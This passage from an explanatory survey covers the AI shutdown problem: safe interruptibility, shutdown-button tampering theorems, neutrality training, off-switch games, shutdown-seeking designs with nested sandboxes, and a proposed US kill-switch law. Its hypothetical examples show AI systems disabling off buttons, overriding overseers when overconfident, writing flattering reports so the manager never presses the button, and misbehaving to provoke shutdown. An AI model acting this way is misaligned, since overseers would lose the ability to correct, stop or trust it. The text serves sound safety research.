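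When several systems learn side by side, each may learn from interruptions of the others as well as its own, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the manager often halts one assistant, a second assistant that depends on the first one's orders may learn to steer the first away from her. The result for a single learner does not naturally extend to this case, so El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different definition of safe interruptibility for groups.

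Safe interruptibility has the advantage of applying to training methods that people use in practice, but it has the same weakness as utility indifference. A system that behaves as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to keep its off button working, and may break it while doing something else.

### Why a preference for carrying on leads to tampering

Thornley's first theorem shows that even weak conditions can lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. It considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The theorem rests on six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out.

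- Whether the agent prefers one option to another doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two results.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between results to which it is indifferent.
- It predicts its own later choices and plans backwards from them.
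- It cares about what tampering leads to, but not about the tampering itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the assistant and shutdown is worth 2, and the manager will press the button with probability 30% if the assistant does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If tampering can cut the probability to 10%, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so the assistant tampers, without any hostility towards the manager or special fear of shutdown.

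Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* also reports, in an earlier version of its abstract, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its shutdown button. An assistant that values next year's orders almost as highly as today's has more to lose from a shutdown than one that cares only about today's.

Some philosophers reject one or another of the first five assumptions even for people, but Thornley focuses on the theorem's requirement that the agent have a preference between the results with and without a button press. An agent without that preference could avoid the theorem's conclusion.

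### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Since a later shutdown means a longer run, such an agent would have no preference about when it is shut down. For example, it might prefer a long run in which it collects 3 coins to an equally long run in which it collects 2, but have no preference between either of these and a short run in which it collects 1.

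The agent's preferences must be incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks some pairs of outcomes nor treats them as equal. If it were indifferent in the ordinary sense, treating the short run as exactly equal to each of the long runs, it would also have to treat 3 coins as equal to 2. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a teacher will usually still be undecided after the school offers another $100 a year. Utility indifference, by contrast, requires an exact tie, which any small improvement would break.

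*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. An agent with no preference about how long it runs before being shut down should therefore choose at random when it can simply pick the length, and then do as well as possible in that time.

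Usually an agent can only influence the odds of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives an example of a system writing a legal brief. The system has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its brief scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case its brief scores 9. It can spend time on a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the lost time lowers the scores to 1 and 7.

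The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a system that maximizes its average score writes it. A neutral system doesn't, because the script makes the brief worse at either length. Most ways of resisting a shutdown take some time or effort, and a neutral system is supposed to treat that effort as a waste.

### How the training works

The training method gives the agent less reward for a length that it has chosen often. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried it on simple agents, and Cullen and colleagues moved on to neural networks. Their agents walk around a small grid collecting coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so an agent chooses a longer run by stepping on it. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without being able to tell the attempts apart. Its reward for attempt *i* is

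λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × coins collected / most coins possible in a run of that length

where *n* counts the earlier attempts in which it chose that length, *k* is the number of lengths on offer, and λ was 0.9 in these experiments. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one four times. A perfect fifth long run earns 0.9², or 0.81. A perfect short run earns 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent would like to alternate, but it can't tell which attempt it is on, so it does best by choosing at random.

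Cullen and colleagues score the results on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*), where Pr(*l*) is the probability of length *l*. With two lengths, it runs from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1 for an even split. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, averaged over the lengths it chooses:

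usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × expected coins in a run of length *l* / most coins possible in such a run

Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run at most 3. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every available coin has a neutrality of 1 and a usefulness of 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1. It collects an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 coins. An agent that always chooses the long run and collects every coin averages 3, with the same usefulness but a neutrality of 0. The usefulness measure therefore does not reflect the coins the first agent loses by choosing the short run half the time.

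The researchers tested the agents on grids not used in training. Agents trained with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0 and a usefulness of 0.67 or 0.64, depending on the learning algorithm. With the new reward, neutrality was 0.75 or 0.77 and usefulness was 0.74 for both algorithms. An agent that splits its choices 79 to 21 has a neutrality of about 0.74, so these agents varied the length they chose considerably but were still some way from an even split.

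The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Ordinary agents did better than the new agents on the training grids but worse on unseen grids, perhaps because random choices keep an agent from memorizing the grids it trains on. The 32 repetitions did not slow learning much. Within 10 million steps, a tenth of the full training, the new agents were already more useful than the ordinary ones on unseen grids.

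These worlds are still very simple, and an agent that collects coins in one learns nothing about overseers or how to deceive them. The same training was also tested on four language models. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the share of answers in which the model gave something up to be shut down later by 5 to 20 percentage points, but that share was still between 66% and 93%.

Even perfect neutrality would leave gaps. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to delay a shutdown, but it may still delay one if the same action also improves its work however long it runs. It may also build other agents, and a reply to a reader in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that these preferences alone don't rule this out. If the agent just copies itself, the copies will be neutral too, and making agents that aren't neutral would take extra work. It also won't make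 an effort to keep the project secret, so people would probably notice. That makes the gap smaller than the one in utility indifference, but the argument relies on people monitoring the agent.

Training for neutrality might be as hard as training for good goals, which would make it a poor fallback. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can observe the length of a run directly and the rule is simple. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether it is easier.

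### What a request changes

Thorstad doubts that the theorem describes the situation that matters. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and Thorstad asks him to drop it, the dog does. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but would rather drop it than disobey. The theorem covers only the first kind of preference, because its setup doesn't include anyone asking the agent to do anything.

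Once a person has asked the agent to shut down, the agent may take the request as evidence that carrying on would end badly. It may also care about the request itself. The sixth assumption then fails, because an agent that respects people's wishes isn't indifferent between honouring a request and tampering with the button to defy it.

Thornley can reply that this describes a well-disposed agent, while his proposal is meant for one whose training went wrong. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to build agents that always do what people want. He compares this to his dog, which is not perfectly obedient but will not eat him. He thinks that causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning would be a much more serious failure, and that someone has to argue for the steps that lead from one to the other.

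Another reply doesn't require such a badly disposed agent. A preference for obeying requests takes effect only once somebody makes one, so the agent may still prefer that nobody ask. A dog that always drops things on command may learn to eat them behind the sofa, and a purchasing assistant that always obeys the off button may write cheerful reports so that the manager never thinks of pressing it. Thorstad's own version of the problem rules this out by requiring that the agent not try to prevent requests. To answer the reply fully, he would need an agent that wants people to be able to make an informed request, which is closer to the broad corrigibility of Soares and colleagues than to a dog's obedience.

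### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's other objection is that there is no limit to the safety tax neutrality can impose. He compares a neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion, he would be better off with the money. The man overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible length of time before shutdown but ignores its ability to bring about the better length.

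In the coin example, the agent loses an average of 1 coin out of a possible 3. If the long run offers 1,001 coins and the short run still offers 1, choosing each half the time yields an average of 501, which is 500 fewer than always choosing the long run. The loss grows without limit as the prize rises, yet the agent keeps choosing at random. With two lengths, the loss is always less than half of the larger prize. But if the agent chooses evenly among ten lengths and only the longest is worth much, it loses about nine-tenths.

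Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves this out. They write that the average number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but that an agent can do well on that measure only by preferring longer runs, and such an agent may resist shutdown. Thornley could add that the example exaggerates the loss of usefulness, because it lets the agent choose its own run length. In an office, the manager mostly decides when the assistant stops. If she is equally likely to stop it on Wednesday or Friday, a neutral assistant takes those odds as given and plans its orders as well as it can for both. It doesn't have to decide at random when to quit. Thornley argues that neutral agents can therefore be useful in the ordinary sense, though Cullen and colleagues leave the experiment for future work.

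This reply works less well for jobs that require the assistant to keep itself running. A good assistant might spend ten minutes renewing its software licence so that it can finish a large order next week. An assistant that is neutral about being stopped would have no reason to do so if those ten minutes made its work slightly worse whether or not the licence ran out. The manager could renew the licence herself, but only if she noticed that it was about to expire.

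## The case for systems that defer to a stop or seek it

Indifference removes a system's reason to resist a stop but doesn't give it a reason to keep its off button working. Other proposals might give it one by having the system learn from people's decisions about whether to stop it, rank obedience above its task, or treat shutting down as its goal.

### What a machine can learn from a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

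Suppose the person knows what the plan is worth to her and never makes a mistake. She then allows the plan only if it is good for her and switches the robot off only if it is bad. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot would still have a reason to protect itself from lightning, which strikes whether or not the plan is good.

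*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Given Rob's information, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

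Alice never misjudges a hotel, but real people make mistakes. Suppose the purchasing assistant is considering a bulk order that is worth 10 to the office with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Whether the order is good or bad, the manager misjudges it with probability *e*. The assistant's options are worth

ordering at once: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

asking first: 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

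If the order is more likely good than bad, asking is better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the assistant should ask if the manager is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at *p* = 0.95, only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the less confident assistant gets 5 by asking and 2 by ordering at once, so it asks. The more confident one gets 8.5 by asking and 9 by ordering at once, so it orders without asking her.

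The assistant defers only to someone it considers less error-prone than itself, since 1 − *p* is its estimate of its own chance of being wrong. The calculation doesn't depend on whether that estimate is justified, so an assistant that wrongly puts *p* at 0.95 ignores the manager just as readily as one with good evidence for that value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get a similar result in a more general model. The robot's belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person errs more often when less is at stake. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

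σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with the plan's value, on average) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the robot's best guess)

Uncertainty increases the first term, and a strong opinion in either direction increases the weight on being overridden. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the bell curve and this pattern of errors as unrealistic in most cases, and instead allows any distribution and any pattern of errors. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

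Some disobedience of this kind seems right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and nobody would want the car to let the toddler switch it off. But the car ignores the toddler for the same reason an overconfident assistant ignores its manager. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the approach's reliance on uncertainty is a strength or a flaw.

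Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would no longer know which plan to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from. They also note that, in the game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision. If it could learn about them in another way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

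### When the machine is wrong about what it doesn't know

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a system's reason to defer. In the example, good and bad conditions are equally likely. A risky plan is worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad ones, while a safe plan is always worth 1. One system in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the risky plan at 54 in bad conditions. It is correctly uncertain about the conditions, but it expects at least 2 from the risky plan either way, so nothing the person tells it about the conditions can change its choice.

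The faulty system meets bad conditions in 5% of games and loses 50 each time. That lowers its average result by 2.5, which is more than it can gain in any game. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the system treats the command as advice about something it has already decided. Carey says a mistaken prior, the system's starting belief about what people value, can cause the same problem.

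Carey then tries forcing the system to obey the command. A person can now ask for the safe plan and stop any system that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the command, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes sound systems shut down as well, so they do no work. Carey concludes that the stop should depend on a small, separate module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for people to verify. The rest of the system should also have some slight reason to keep the module.

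Defenders of deference could reply that developers can test a system's model of people before relying on it. In one scheme, the system obeys every instruction for a trial period. It then acts on its own judgment only if it could predict those instructions accurately, and otherwise it keeps obeying. Carey's counterexample is a system that can't tell two actions apart. If the purchasing assistant confuses cancelling a purchase with postponing it, it could correctly predict "cancel or postpone" every time, pass the test, and then postpone every purchase the manager wants to cancel.

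Neth's objections apply even without a programming error. The game relies on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse on average. This holds for an agent that maximises average utility and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to look at evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating can also take too much computation to be practical, and an agent that knows it might update badly sometimes has reason to refuse even free information.

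A referee suggested not building cautious agents. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but many people are cautious themselves and may want an assistant that shares their attitude to risk. His argument about updating is harder to avoid, since no real system updates perfectly. But it shows only that an agent would refuse to learn in some situations, which may be rare.

The more practical objection is that Rob might misunderstand Alice. Suppose the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with booking at once worth 40 and asking worth 40.5. If Rob hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse with probability *e*, asking is worth only 40.5 − 41*e*, so he will book without asking if the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. Rob could ask again if the line is bad, but repeating the question won't help if Alice is mistaken about the hotel.

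Training can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers without letting them say that they can't compare the two. A person who can't compare them but has to choose may choose differently on another day. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that she will then seem irrational to the system, which weakens its reason to defer to her. They also prove that a system assisting an imperfectly rational person will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she values. Standard neural networks usually give a single best estimate instead.

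### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, even a robot that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by acting without her permission.

In the main example, an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely. Suitable code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, which scores −1, while code for 2.0 crashes 1.0, which scores −5.

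If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user can't tell whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0, agreeing would be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, it would be worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average across the two versions is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is new, so she agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

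Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit. When she can see the full number, it asks about one kind of code and runs the other without permission. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves fewer questions.

The problem goes away if the assistant can report everything it has observed, because it then loses nothing by always asking. In the file example, it would only have to add "old" or "new" to its question. The difficulty remains for systems that observe more than they can report. Garber and colleagues show that allowing such a system one more possible message can change it from always asking to almost never asking.

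Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant could do harm by avoiding shutdown even if it does so only when this raises the user's average payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. Their model has only one round and assumes that asking the user carries no penalty, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

*Human Control* gives four conditions under which a system of this type never keeps running when an attentive person would have asked it to stop. Two of them are that the system knows everything the person has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Few systems would meet the first condition, and an office manager who sometimes presses the button by mistake doesn't meet the second.

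### Ranking the stop above the task

A system that defers because of a calculation can stop deferring when the numbers change. Some designers would therefore give obedience priority over everything else the system values.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. It concerns settings with three features:

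- Shutting down brings a reward of 0 from then on.
- The agent can tamper with its reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary one.
- Some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still bring the agent a positive reward.

No single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every setting of this kind. An agent that can secure high rewards forever by tampering would lose a great deal of reward if it were shut down. The result doesn't cover settings where tampering is impossible, but designers would have to be sure they were in such a setting.

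Nayebi instead proposes scoring five things separately and giving each a different weight. Suppose every order is worth between −10 and 10 to the office. In the simplest case, the following weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions.

| Score | What the system has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Propose a plan and wait, instead of acting or shutting itself down | 43 |
| Switch access | Leave the off switch as likely to work as before | 23 |
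| Truthfulness | Send only true messages | 22 |
| Low impact | Leave its ability to achieve a range of other goals unchanged | 21 |
| Task | Be useful | 1 |

The deference score is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so with a weight of 43, acting without permission lowers the total score by 86. Acting could add at most 85 through the other scores, with 44 from truthfulness, 21 from low impact and 20 from the task. It can't add anything for switch access, because waiting already gets the best possible score there. The assistant therefore always waits, however confident it is and however little the manager knows. Nayebi proves that for a single round, the best policy for such a system also keeps the switch working and never lies.

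The weights work because the value of the task has a limit. If a single order could be worth 1,000, the assistant would give up the 86 and place the order without asking. Benavoli and colleagues don't assume such a limit. Without one, a penalty of 1,000 for evading a stop fails as soon as carrying on is worth 1,001. They therefore argue that once someone has said "stop", evading the stop must be infinitely worse than obeying it.

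*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a learning system, the "child", in a simple world. The child gets rewards of its own and a reward for care, which it earns by serving the requests of a "mother" who interrupts it. It can also switch her off, and by the paper's calculation it does so once the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times its own reward. In the simulations, a child with a high enough reward of its own often switched the mother off when she asked it to stop. To prevent this, the reward for care would have to grow along with the child's other rewards.

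Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexical ranking, in which the system compares two actions by their value for the task only if both obey the stop equally well. A dictionary similarly orders words by their second letter only if their first letters are the same. The ranking depends on the instruction, so the system continues its task if a person tells it to carry on. In theory, this makes the system both useful and easy to shut down.

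A strict ranking can make a system check its off button endlessly, because a plan that is even one in a billion more likely to obey a future stop ranks above any more useful plan. A weighted sum avoids this, because a tiny change in the risk of disobeying barely changes the total. But it also lets a large enough gain in the task outweigh a small increase in that risk.

Both guarantees assume that the system really has the values its designers intended. Benavoli and colleagues admit that it is hard to teach a system from examples of people's choices that its preference about shutdown should depend on the instruction. Nayebi allows for some error in what the system has learned and proves an upper limit on the probability that it acts without permission, shuts itself down, lies or has more impact than it should. With the weights above, the limit is

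7/3 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

If each error is 0.01, the limit is about 12%. But the scoring error is the largest in any situation the system could face, and developers can measure errors only in the situations they test. Nayebi's abstract also claims a limit for systems that act over many steps and build other systems, and describes the remaining problem as collecting data that cover enough cases and learning to generalise from them. Yet people are most likely to need the off switch in unfamiliar situations. If an attacker can modify the system, no general method can determine whether the modified system will ever become incorrigible, though Nayebi shows that checks over a limited period remain practical. Perez (2026) judges in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the law on stopping AI, that engineers have made real progress on resistance but have not reached a robust solution.

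Perfect obedience doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can do harm on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. His design does no harm on average if shutting down isn't itself harmful on average and the overseer switches the system off whenever she has reason to expect that to be better. The manager would also have to approve every order. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the manager 90%, the assistant's deference lowers the average result from 9 to 8.5.

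### Giving a system the goal of shutting down

A system that obeys stop orders is useful only if someone gives the order. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may misjudge a system or be tempted to keep it running because it is so useful. Conitzer therefore considers a system whose main goal is to shut itself down, and which does useful work only if it can't. Once it became capable enough to escape its limits, it would use that ability to switch itself off.

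Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed the same idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. As Conitzer describes it, their system could reach a shutdown button by using dangerous abilities, or people could offer it the button in exchange for completed tasks. The purchasing assistant, for example, might be allowed to shut down after a month of good orders. If it became able to break into the office's control software, it would switch itself off before the month was over.

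Conitzer's design places the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep a program away from the rest of the computer. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the system break out, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. The designers could also set up a website that shuts the system down on a single visit, to guard against unrestricted internet access. To guard against manipulation, they could include puzzles that require an understanding of other minds but are easier to solve than a real person is to manipulate.

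The goal needs careful wording. A system whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources to press it repeatedly. A system whose only goal is to shut down might do so destructively, and Conitzer gives the example of blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests giving the system the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. The system should also do this quickly, without first building other systems to keep it off.

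A system that seeks shutdown has an incentive to misbehave until somebody switches it off, which is what worried Soares and colleagues. The purchasing assistant could order four hundred chairs to get the manager to press the button. Conitzer's design partly addresses this, since any ability to do serious harm should also give the system an easier way to get itself shut down. For example, a system that can persuade people to cause damage can presumably persuade someone to visit a website that triggers the shutdown.

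But an assistant needs no dangerous ability to order chairs. The manager could refuse to switch off an assistant that misbehaves, but then she couldn't use the button when she needed it most. Promising to switch the assistant off as a reward for good work might help, provided that it trusts her to keep her promise and that good work gets it switched off sooner than misbehaving would.

A system could also fail to follow the goal as intended. Conitzer gives the example of a language model trained to complete every objective it receives. If this model were told to shut down if possible and otherwise to be helpful, it might delay shutting down until it had finished the helpful part, perhaps making large changes in the world first. Training might also produce a system that seeks shutdown only in the situations its developers check.

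A system that solves the puzzle and shuts itself down late could also cause harm, because people who had depended on it for years would lose it all at once. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system solves either immediately or never, which would also keep it from wasting working time on attempts to shut itself down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the valve would keep anyone from creating a dangerous system. The proof rests on four assumptions and describes each system by its scores on a list of abilities. For example, a dangerous system might score 8 for persuasion and 6 for hacking.

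1. Some lower pair of scores, say 5 and 4, is enough to leave the inner sandbox, and so is anything above it.
2. Before anyone builds the dangerous system, developers test one in between, say with scores of 6 and 5, and finish testing it before they try anything stronger.
3. The system they test immediately breaks out and presses the button.
4. People then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

These assumptions must hold for every dangerous combination of abilities, including very uneven ones. A system that is extremely persuasive but can barely write code needs an exit it can open by persuasion alone, so designers have to foresee every dangerous ability. The second assumption also rules out a sudden jump in ability from one system to the next.

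The fourth assumption is about how the developers respond to a shutdown, and the valve can't enforce it. They might strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on to continue its work. Conitzer allows that this could make sense if they first studied what happened and learned enough to be comfortable proceeding. If they only made the exit harder to find, the next system to get through it would be more capable than the last, and eventually one might be able to break out of the outer sandbox too.

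## The case for switches outside the system

Deference and shutdown-seeking both depend on a system's values, which developers can't yet check reliably. An external switch avoids this problem. If the purchasing assistant ignores its off button, the manager can phone the bank and cancel its card, and the next payment will fail whatever the assistant's values are.

Perez argues that a switch outside the system should work even on a very capable agent, because a language model only produces output. When it "sends" an email, it writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. People can stop that program, for example by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. Perez concludes that because nobody can guarantee that a stop mechanism inside the agent will work, people have to rely on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or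 get around.

The argument holds whether or not AI systems resist shutdown, so people who disagree about that can still agree on the switch. But it depends on people knowing about every program that acts for the agent. If the assistant has opened a credit account with a wholesaler and the manager doesn't know about it, the manager won't think to close it.

### Credentials, servers and chips

The switch closest to the agent's actions revokes the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services. This switch can be very selective, since the manager can cancel the card and leave the assistant its access to the stock list. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that takes this approach, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the US standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying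 who built them, and letting people grant and revoke the agents' access.

The company that runs a model on its servers can also stop answering requests. This stops every agent that depends on the model, including well-behaved ones, but not copies of the model on other people's computers or jobs an agent has already handed to another program.

A switch in the chips would be harder to avoid, because every copy of a model has to run on some hardware. Perez cites James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) on this kind of enforcement. For example, a chip could be built to work only while it holds a valid licence. It would check the licence's digital signature, run for a day, and then need a new licence. The licensing body could stop the system by issuing no more licences. An agent that cut its own network connection could keep running for at most a day before its licence expired.

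Older industries also treat a missing signal as a reason to stop. In many process plants, a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. Perez found a similar rule in the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898. Railwaymen clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn approaching trains. A driver who heard one go off and then saw no signal had to assume danger.

A licence that expires daily also creates risks. A fault at the licensing body could stop every chip that relies on it, including those in hospitals. Longer licences would make such accidents rarer but give a dangerous system more time to run. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep a system running or threaten to switch off everyone else's. Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the controllers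 that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed to make switches compulsory. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses, and the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

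A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would consider a graduated scale of measures. At the lower end, a company might slow the system or disable one ability. It might also move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

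The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
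- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. As the news agency Anadolu points out, officials would have no button of their own, and the company would carry out the order. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify its compliance.

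The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Ordinary violations could cost a company $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company near the $500 million threshold would owe a year's covered revenue after 25 days. But a company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find the fine cheaper than the shutdown. The department could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

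The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late October, the legislation tracker behind PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no votes. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on January 3.

If that fails, he will have to start again in a more favourable House. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Moran will co-chair a new caucus on AI safety. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. In September, the Senate blocked a similar proposal, Senator John Kennedy's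 AI Emergency Button Act.

### Arguments over the bill

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, supporters say that no law now requires the companies with the most powerful models to keep a working way to shut them down. Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority, so that officials don't have to stretch laws written for other purposes. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and argues that companies able to stop their agents will win customers sooner.

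Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* makes the opposing case, largely through an interview with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. Thierer doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. An emergency order does require an incident, a determination and consultation with two other officials, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. But the objection doesn't apply to the companies' own switches, which they could use without waiting for an order.

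Thierer also expects companies to build what the rules require and then stop competing to be safer. That could happen, though the bill's supporters would reply that there is no required minimum today. He worries that Chinese developers, who haven't accepted the limit, would gain ground.

His more serious objection is that a government could abuse the power. *Reason* cites a proposed "internet kill switch" from 2010, which failed partly because people feared for free speech. The AI bill limits orders to certain incidents and allows judicial review, but its definition of a loss of control is so broad that it could include a purchasing assistant that orders unwanted toner to earn a discount, because nobody intended that goal. If the system were large enough to be covered, only the proportionality requirement would keep an ordinary software fault from justifying a drastic order.

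*Reason* also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. But the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. The bill may not even cover the intrusion, because it began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

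Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers the debate premature. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems can't yet seize computers and prevent people from shutting them down. Gates would rather require companies to monitor their systems. Monitoring would help, but monitoring alone can't stop a system.

### The European stop button

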